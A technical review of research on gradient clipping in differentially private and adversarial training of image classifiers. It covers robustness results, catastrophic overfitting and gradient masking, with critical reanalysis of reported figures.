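Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier researchers blamed privacy for the effects of badly chosen settings. They begin with a theorem about linear classifiers on data from two Gaussian classes with opposite means, one with a larger variance than the other. The classifier sums the input's coordinates, and training adjusts only the threshold.

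In a one-dimensional example, the narrow class is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the wide class is centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The most accurate threshold is −0.50, which gives an error of 1.8%. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.1 towards the other class raises the error to 3.1%. The shift affects the narrow class more because it is half of that class's standard deviation. Moving the threshold away from the narrow class, to −0.43, reduces the error under attack to 2.9% but raises the error without an attack to 2.0%.

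Bu and Zhang prove that any threshold displaced in this direction is the best possible one for some attack size. If private training displaces the threshold this way, the private classifier is therefore the most robust linear classifier at that size. They argue that it does, because with a very small C every example shifts the threshold by the same amount, and the two classes shift it in opposite directions, so the shifts cancel at the robust threshold. With equally many examples in each class, however, the shifts would cancel at every other threshold too. Where training settles must then depend on the starting point, the noise and any gradients too small to clip. In their simulation, the private threshold did end up close to the best value for an attack of size 0.075.

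The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns where the boundary lies between two classes of unequal spread. The weights never change, so the Jacobian stays fixed, and the theorem cannot show whether clipping makes a network more or less sensitive to its input.

### Learning rates and frozen features

Bu and Zhang varied C and the learning rate, the two settings that do not affect the privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10 they trained only a linear layer on top of SimCLRv2, a network that others had pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD. They chose each network's settings to maximise either clean accuracy or accuracy under attack at 2/255, and the private networks have a privacy budget of 2.

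| Training | Settings chosen for | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Accuracy | 92.9 | 33.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Private | Robustness | 89.7 | 81.1 | 68.9 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 94.6 | 59.6 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Robustness | 94.3 | 79.8 | 53.6 | 8.1 |

The settings made far more difference than privacy did. In a separate test with a clipping rule that rescales every gradient to length 1, increasing the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 raised the private network's clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but cut its accuracy at 2/255 from 81.0% to 27.0%. The effect was similar but smaller in ordinary training. Tursynbek et al. and Boenisch et al. compared private and ordinary training at one learning rate, so the differences they found could reflect the learning rate rather than privacy.

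The reported robust accuracies are hard to believe. An ordinary linear layer, adversarially trained at only 2/255 on features that had no such training, kept 67.0% accuracy at 8/255, which is close to the best published results for whole networks. At 4/255, three different attacks, including AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, all left the private network with 68.85% accuracy and the ordinary one with 53.56%. The attacks would be expected to agree if they altered the frozen features instead of the pixels, because against a linear layer they would all soon reach much the same solution. It is unclear from the published description whether they did. If they altered the pixels, ordinary PGD would have jumped from one edge of the permitted range to another, because the listed step of 0.1 is more than six times the limit of 4/255.

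Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, provides better evidence. Bu and Zhang trained a convolutional network on it instead of a single layer, with C = 0.1. Under self-adjusting PGD at 4/255, the private network with a budget of 2 kept 67.1% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for the ordinary network, even though the private one had lower clean accuracy. Relaxing the budget to 4 and then 8 raised accuracy under attack to 70.8% and 73.7%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Robustness therefore increased as noise decreased, as in LeNet.

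The advantage did not hold in every test. On MNIST at 16/255, the private network scored 77.7% with a privacy budget of 2 and 85.8% with a budget of 8, compared with 82.1% for the ordinary network. On CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. PGD at 2/255 reduced ResNet-18 to about 1% accuracy with or without private training. A private vision transformer with a budget of 8 kept 10.4% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary one, but both fell to zero at 4/255. Under L2 attacks of size 0.25, the private ResNet-18s were clearly worse, at 46% to 57% compared with 66%.

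All of these attacks use gradients. Bu and Zhang report no gradient-free attacks or transferred examples, the tests that exposed gradient masking in the MNIST networks. Their Fashion-MNIST results show no obvious masking, since switching from PGD to self-adjusting PGD lowered the private network's accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 11 for the ordinary network. The boundary attack would be a more direct check.

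### How far the studies conflict

The main claims are compatible. Tursynbek and colleagues found that private training can reduce robustness in some settings, and Bu and Zhang found that it need not in others. Boenisch and colleagues got their worst results with C = 10 and noise, whereas Bu and Zhang mostly used values of C between about 0.06 and 0.25. Boenisch and colleagues came closest to those values with σ = 1.3 and C = 1. In that setting, the custom network was slightly more robust than the ordinary one by some measures and slightly less by others.

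Results for small clipping bounds still conflict. With C = 1, LeNet lost nearly 20 points of accuracy under PGD in the experiments of Tursynbek and colleagues, while the Fashion-MNIST network gained about 14 points with C = 0.1. The two experiments used different datasets, architectures, learning rates, clipping bounds and attacks, so nobody can attribute the difference in results to any one of these. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites both lines of work without choosing between them.

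Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a theory that covers clipping and noise separately. They study a simple ReLU network with m units per class and inputs made of patches with d values each. After T steps, an attack can raise their bound on the loss by an amount that grows with

TC/m + √(Td)·s/m + √d·s₀

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and s₀ that of the starting weights. Each clipped gradient has length at most C, so over T steps the clipped updates can lengthen the weights in proportion to TC. Noise lengthens them like a random walk, in proportion to √T. Longer weights let the same change in the input move the scores further.

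In DP-SGD, s is proportional to C, so a smaller C shrinks both of the first two terms. That agrees with the good results at small C and the poor ones at C = 10. However, the expression is an upper bound, so a larger value does not prove that the network is more vulnerable, although Xu and Chen read it that way for noise. Tighter clipping also slows learning and loosens another part of their bound, which covers clean images.

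Their experiments suggest that a small C is not enough to make a network robust. With C = 0.1 and a privacy budget of 3, a small convolutional network had 58% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 3% under PGD at 4/255. PGD may overstate even this robust accuracy. They do not report the accuracy of a non-private network under the same attack, so the 3% does not show that private training caused the low accuracy. Bu and Zhang report a much higher 68.9% at the same perturbation limit for a linear layer trained privately on pretrained features.

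## Clipping parameter gradients in adversarial training

In adversarial training, clipping stops the weights from moving too far in one update, whereas in private training it limits how much any one record can influence them. The defence comes from training on attacked images, and clipping is meant only to keep that training stable. It could help with networks that are trained against a single-step attack, which can suddenly lose their robustness partway through, and with some vision transformers that otherwise fail to learn at all.

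### Training against a single step

Single-step adversarial training uses FGSM instead of multi-step PGD to save computation. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) found that 30 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 took 22.5 minutes with a single-step attack and 124.2 minutes with ten-step PGD.

Training with FGSM, the faster method, can lead to catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy under PGD falls to around zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays the same or rises. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' FGSM-trained ImageNet network failed in much the same way after epoch 43.

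*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded the collapse around epoch 23 in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives the paper's measurements on test images.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

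Gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an image and at a random nearby point, fell from almost 1 to almost 0 within an epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step raised the loss nearly as much as PGD's multiple steps.

A popular variant, FGSM-RS, takes its step from a random point in the permitted range. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, this only postponed the problem, raising the largest workable training limit from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was zero. They argue that the random start helps only because it shortens the average perturbation, which suits a loss that is linear only close to the image. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 did about as well, with 45.35% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS.

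Shorter perturbations are one way to avoid the collapse, but training can also avoid it with larger ones. *Make Some Noise* (De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) added stronger noise and left out the step that cuts the result back to the permitted range, which papers on this subject also call clipping. The perturbations were larger than those of FGSM-RS, but training did not collapse.

### How the network learns to mask its gradient

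FGSM training measures the loss at one perturbed copy of each image, chosen using the network's own gradient. The training objective does not distinguish between a loss that is low because the network classifies the whole permitted region correctly and one that is low because the loss surface has bent so that the gradient leads to a harmless copy.

After the collapse, PGD still finds adversarial examples, but a single step along the gradient no longer reaches them. The network has learned this gradient masking without any rounding, randomness or wrapper. Golgooni and colleagues compared the signs of the changes that FGSM and ten-step PGD make to each pixel value. The share of signs that differed rose from 17.58% one epoch before the collapse to 48.53% one epoch after it, close to the 50% expected if the signs were random.

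The masking also defeats short versions of PGD. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The rise in clean accuracy makes sense because, once the FGSM examples are harmless, the network is in effect training on clean images. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have recorded an improvement.

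A very small network can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a single convolutional layer with four filters at 10/255, and after the collapse one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel-level noise. Its ReLU units were mostly off for a clean image, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. If all the units have equal outgoing weights, the cosine between the two gradients is

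(units on at both points) / √(units on at the first × units on at the second)

Suppose 2 of 400 units are on at the image, and noise switches on another 198. The cosine between the two on/off patterns is 2/√(2 × 200), or 0.1. Setting this filter to zero raised the measured alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not find particular filters responsible for the low alignment.

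Their remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse, but it needs double backpropagation and made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

### Sudden jumps or slow drift

The argument for clipping is that unusually large weight updates cause the collapse. Golgooni and colleagues proposed this because the sign function in FGSM jumps at zero. If the loss derivative for a pixel value changes from 0.0001 to −0.0001, FGSM's change to that value flips from +8/255 to −8/255. Adversarially trained networks tend to have many derivatives close to zero late in training, so a small change in the weights can produce very different training examples, which could cause a large update.

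The weights of three convolution kernels changed abruptly in the same epoch that accuracy under PGD collapsed. Both were measured once per epoch, so the timing does not show which came first.

Their mathematical argument is weaker. They differentiate the FGSM perturbation with respect to the weights, which gives an infinite term wherever a loss derivative is exactly zero. They argue that at a minimum of the loss, the ordinary parameter gradient would have to cancel this term, so the update would be huge. But training treats the finished perturbation as fixed, so the computed gradient excludes the infinite term and stays finite. The argument therefore shows that the usual condition for a minimum fails at such points, but not that training takes enormous steps there.

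Pan's measurements suggest a more gradual process. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, and the fall took about 75 batches. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Because the loss is nearly flat along that line, its gradient does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the average.

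If that account is right, a cap on each update would slow the drift without stopping it. The two accounts could both be true, since Pan's result concerns the loss along the path and not the length of the steps. Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. This worked with a modified single-step method whose average stays robust, but not with plain FGSM training. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the resets, whereas two of the four collapsed without them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

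Other recent work offers little support for clipping as a cure. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training examples appear whose loss falls under the attack instead of rising. A low loss usually goes with a small parameter gradient, so clipping would probably not affect these examples. Two other papers describe the collapsed network more than the size of its updates. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoored network, which has overfitted to a trigger in its input. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share.

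### Three clipping thresholds

Golgooni and colleagues tested clipping in an appendix, as a starting point for later research. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with FGSM-RS at a limit of 8/255 and a step of 16/255. A network trained with that step size but without clipping had collapsed. The table gives accuracy in per cent over three random seeds, with standard deviations. The attack is 50-step PGD at 8/255.

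| Clipping threshold | Clean | PGD-50 | PGD-50, best seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46.67 ± 0.28 | 35.11 ± 0.04 | 35.16 |
| 0.06 | 69.04 ± 0.56 | 45.48 ± 0.17 | 45.67 |
| 0.10 | 78.23 ± 2.08 | 31.11 ± 22.00 | 48.51 |

The three runs at a threshold of 0.10 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The other two accuracies can be calculated from the mean, the standard deviation and the best result. If the standard deviation divides by the number of runs, the three accuracies were about 48.5%, 44.8% and 0.1%. If it divides by one fewer, they were about 48.5%, 38.4% and 6.4%. The first set is more plausible because collapsed runs usually end near zero. In both cases at least one run collapsed, and no run scored near the mean of 31.11%.

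The tighter thresholds gave consistent results, but the networks learned much less. As in DP-SGD, lowering a threshold that already clips nearly every gradient works like lowering the learning rate. At 0.02 the updates would be a fifth as long as at 0.10, with the same 30 epochs of training. A network that classifies only 46.67% of clean images correctly cannot have high robust accuracy.

This explanation assumes that the threshold caps the norm of the whole gradient, which the paper does not specify. A cap on each coordinate seems unlikely, because it should not have hindered learning so much. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so capping each coordinate at 0.02 would still allow a gradient norm of up to 67.

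Slower learning could also explain why the tighter thresholds looked stable. The collapse tends to come late in training, and a network that moves a fifth as far per step may not reach that stage in 30 epochs. Golgooni and colleagues' main method similarly needs a stronger setting to avoid the collapse over 100 epochs than over 52. Longer runs at thresholds of 0.02 and 0.06 would show whether clipping prevents the collapse or only delays it.

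Even at its best stable setting, clipping, which limits the size of the weight update, worked less well than using a shorter attack step. FGSM-RS with a step of 10/255 and no clipping had 45.10% accuracy under PGD-50 and 84.32% on clean images. Clipping at 0.06 gave almost the same robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 15 points lower.

The main method, ZeroGrad, modifies the gradient of the loss with respect to the input while building each training example. It sets the smallest entries to zero (the smallest 35% on CIFAR-10), so the corresponding pixels keep their random starting offset. ZeroGrad does not clip the parameter gradient, and it takes almost no extra time. It reached 47.55% accuracy under PGD-50 and 43.48% under AutoAttack.

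Golgooni and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for the clipped networks, and AutoAttack can expose weaknesses that PGD misses. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than twenty fast methods under the same conditions, three times each. One method, ELLE, which encourages local linearity, averaged 47.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 (standard deviation 8.82) and 32.46% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.27). If two of the runs scored alike, the third probably had about 37% accuracy under PGD-50 and only 3% under AutoAttack. A clipped network at any of the three thresholds could also be much less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD.

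In the same benchmark, ZeroGrad averaged 45.94% accuracy under AutoAttack and GradAlign 47.99%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so these figures do not measure how often training collapsed later.

### Exploding gradients in vision transformers

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used clipping for the more conventional purpose of controlling exploding gradients. They took networks pretrained to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs and adversarially trained them with ten-step PGD at 8/255. In the transformers, the norm of the parameter gradient exploded at the start of adversarial training. If that norm were 1,000, one step at their learning rate of 0.1 would move the weights a distance of 100, enough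 to undo much of the pretraining. Clipping the gradient to an L2 norm of 1 reduces the distance to 0.1.

They trained each network with and without clipping on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Three of the networks (ViT-B, DeiT-S and Swin-B) are transformers, and the other two are convolutional. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10, unclipped | CIFAR-10, clipped | Imagenette, unclipped | Imagenette, clipped |
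|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.00 | 48.33 | 10.00 | 64.20 |
| DeiT-S | 10.00 | 47.26 | 10.00 | 60.20 |
| Swin-B | 44.90 | 45.28 | 73.00 | 74.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.02 | 49.19 | 61.00 | 61.00 |
| WideResNet-50 | 51.33 | 51.05 | 62.00 | 60.80 |

ViT-B and DeiT-S trained successfully only with clipping. Without it, their accuracy was 10% both on clean images and under AutoAttack. This is the level of guessing, so they probably gave every image the same label. Catastrophic overfitting leaves clean accuracy intact, so it does not explain this failure. As with the networks of Pham and colleagues that failed to learn, the accuracy under AutoAttack does not indicate robustness.

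Mo and colleagues describe the improvement in Swin-B as notable, but it is only 0.38 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on Imagenette. Their Imagenette percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests they used 500 test images, so 1 point would be five images. The WideResNet-50 lost 1.2 points on Imagenette with clipping, which they count as almost no effect. They report no repeated runs, so the Swin-B gain should also be counted as almost no effect.

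They conclude that clipping seems necessary for adversarially training transformers. The experiment supports this for ViT-B and DeiT-S with their recipe, but they do not report results for a lower learning rate without clipping, which might also have prevented the explosion. Their results for ConViT-S, a transformer with some built-in preference for local patterns, suggest that starting with a weaker training attack can help a great deal. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was only 30.60% with the standard recipe, but rose to 48.71% when they weakened the attack at first and strengthened it over the early epochs.

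Their threshold of 1 is also 10 to 50 times higher than those in the ZeroGrad experiment, if those also cap the norm. A cap this high mostly affects rare, very large gradients, which may be why it hardly affected the convolutional networks. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) also try to limit the effect of extreme values, but in training without adversarial examples. They clip each example's gradient separately. An AlexNet trained this way on CIFAR-100 did better than one trained with ordinary clipping, even after they allowed for the extra computing time.

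### Effects on the loss gradient

Both clipping experiments measured how well training went. They did not measure the gradient of a clipped network's loss with respect to its input pixels, so they cannot show whether clipping makes a network less sensitive to changes in those pixels. Mo and colleagues plotted the norm of the parameter gradient. Golgooni and colleagues compared attack directions for FGSM and their own methods, but not for the clipped runs.

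Mo and colleagues' other results are evidence against heavy gradient masking in clipped transformers. With the standard recipe plus image blending, ViT-B had 52.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, 52.71% under 100 steps and 49.06% under AutoAttack. A drop of under 4 points from PGD to AutoAttack is typical of an adversarially trained network. Gomes's clipped network, by contrast, had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

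Any effect of clipping on the loss gradient is easiest to isolate in the convolutional networks, because they train successfully with or without clipping. Clipping changed their accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 1.2 points in either direction, so any effect on the loss gradient probably did little for robustness. For single-step training, a fair test would compare the gradient alignment of clipped and unclipped networks that had not collapsed and had similar clean accuracy. If only the unclipped network had collapsed, the two would differ greatly in alignment even if clipping had only prevented the collapse.
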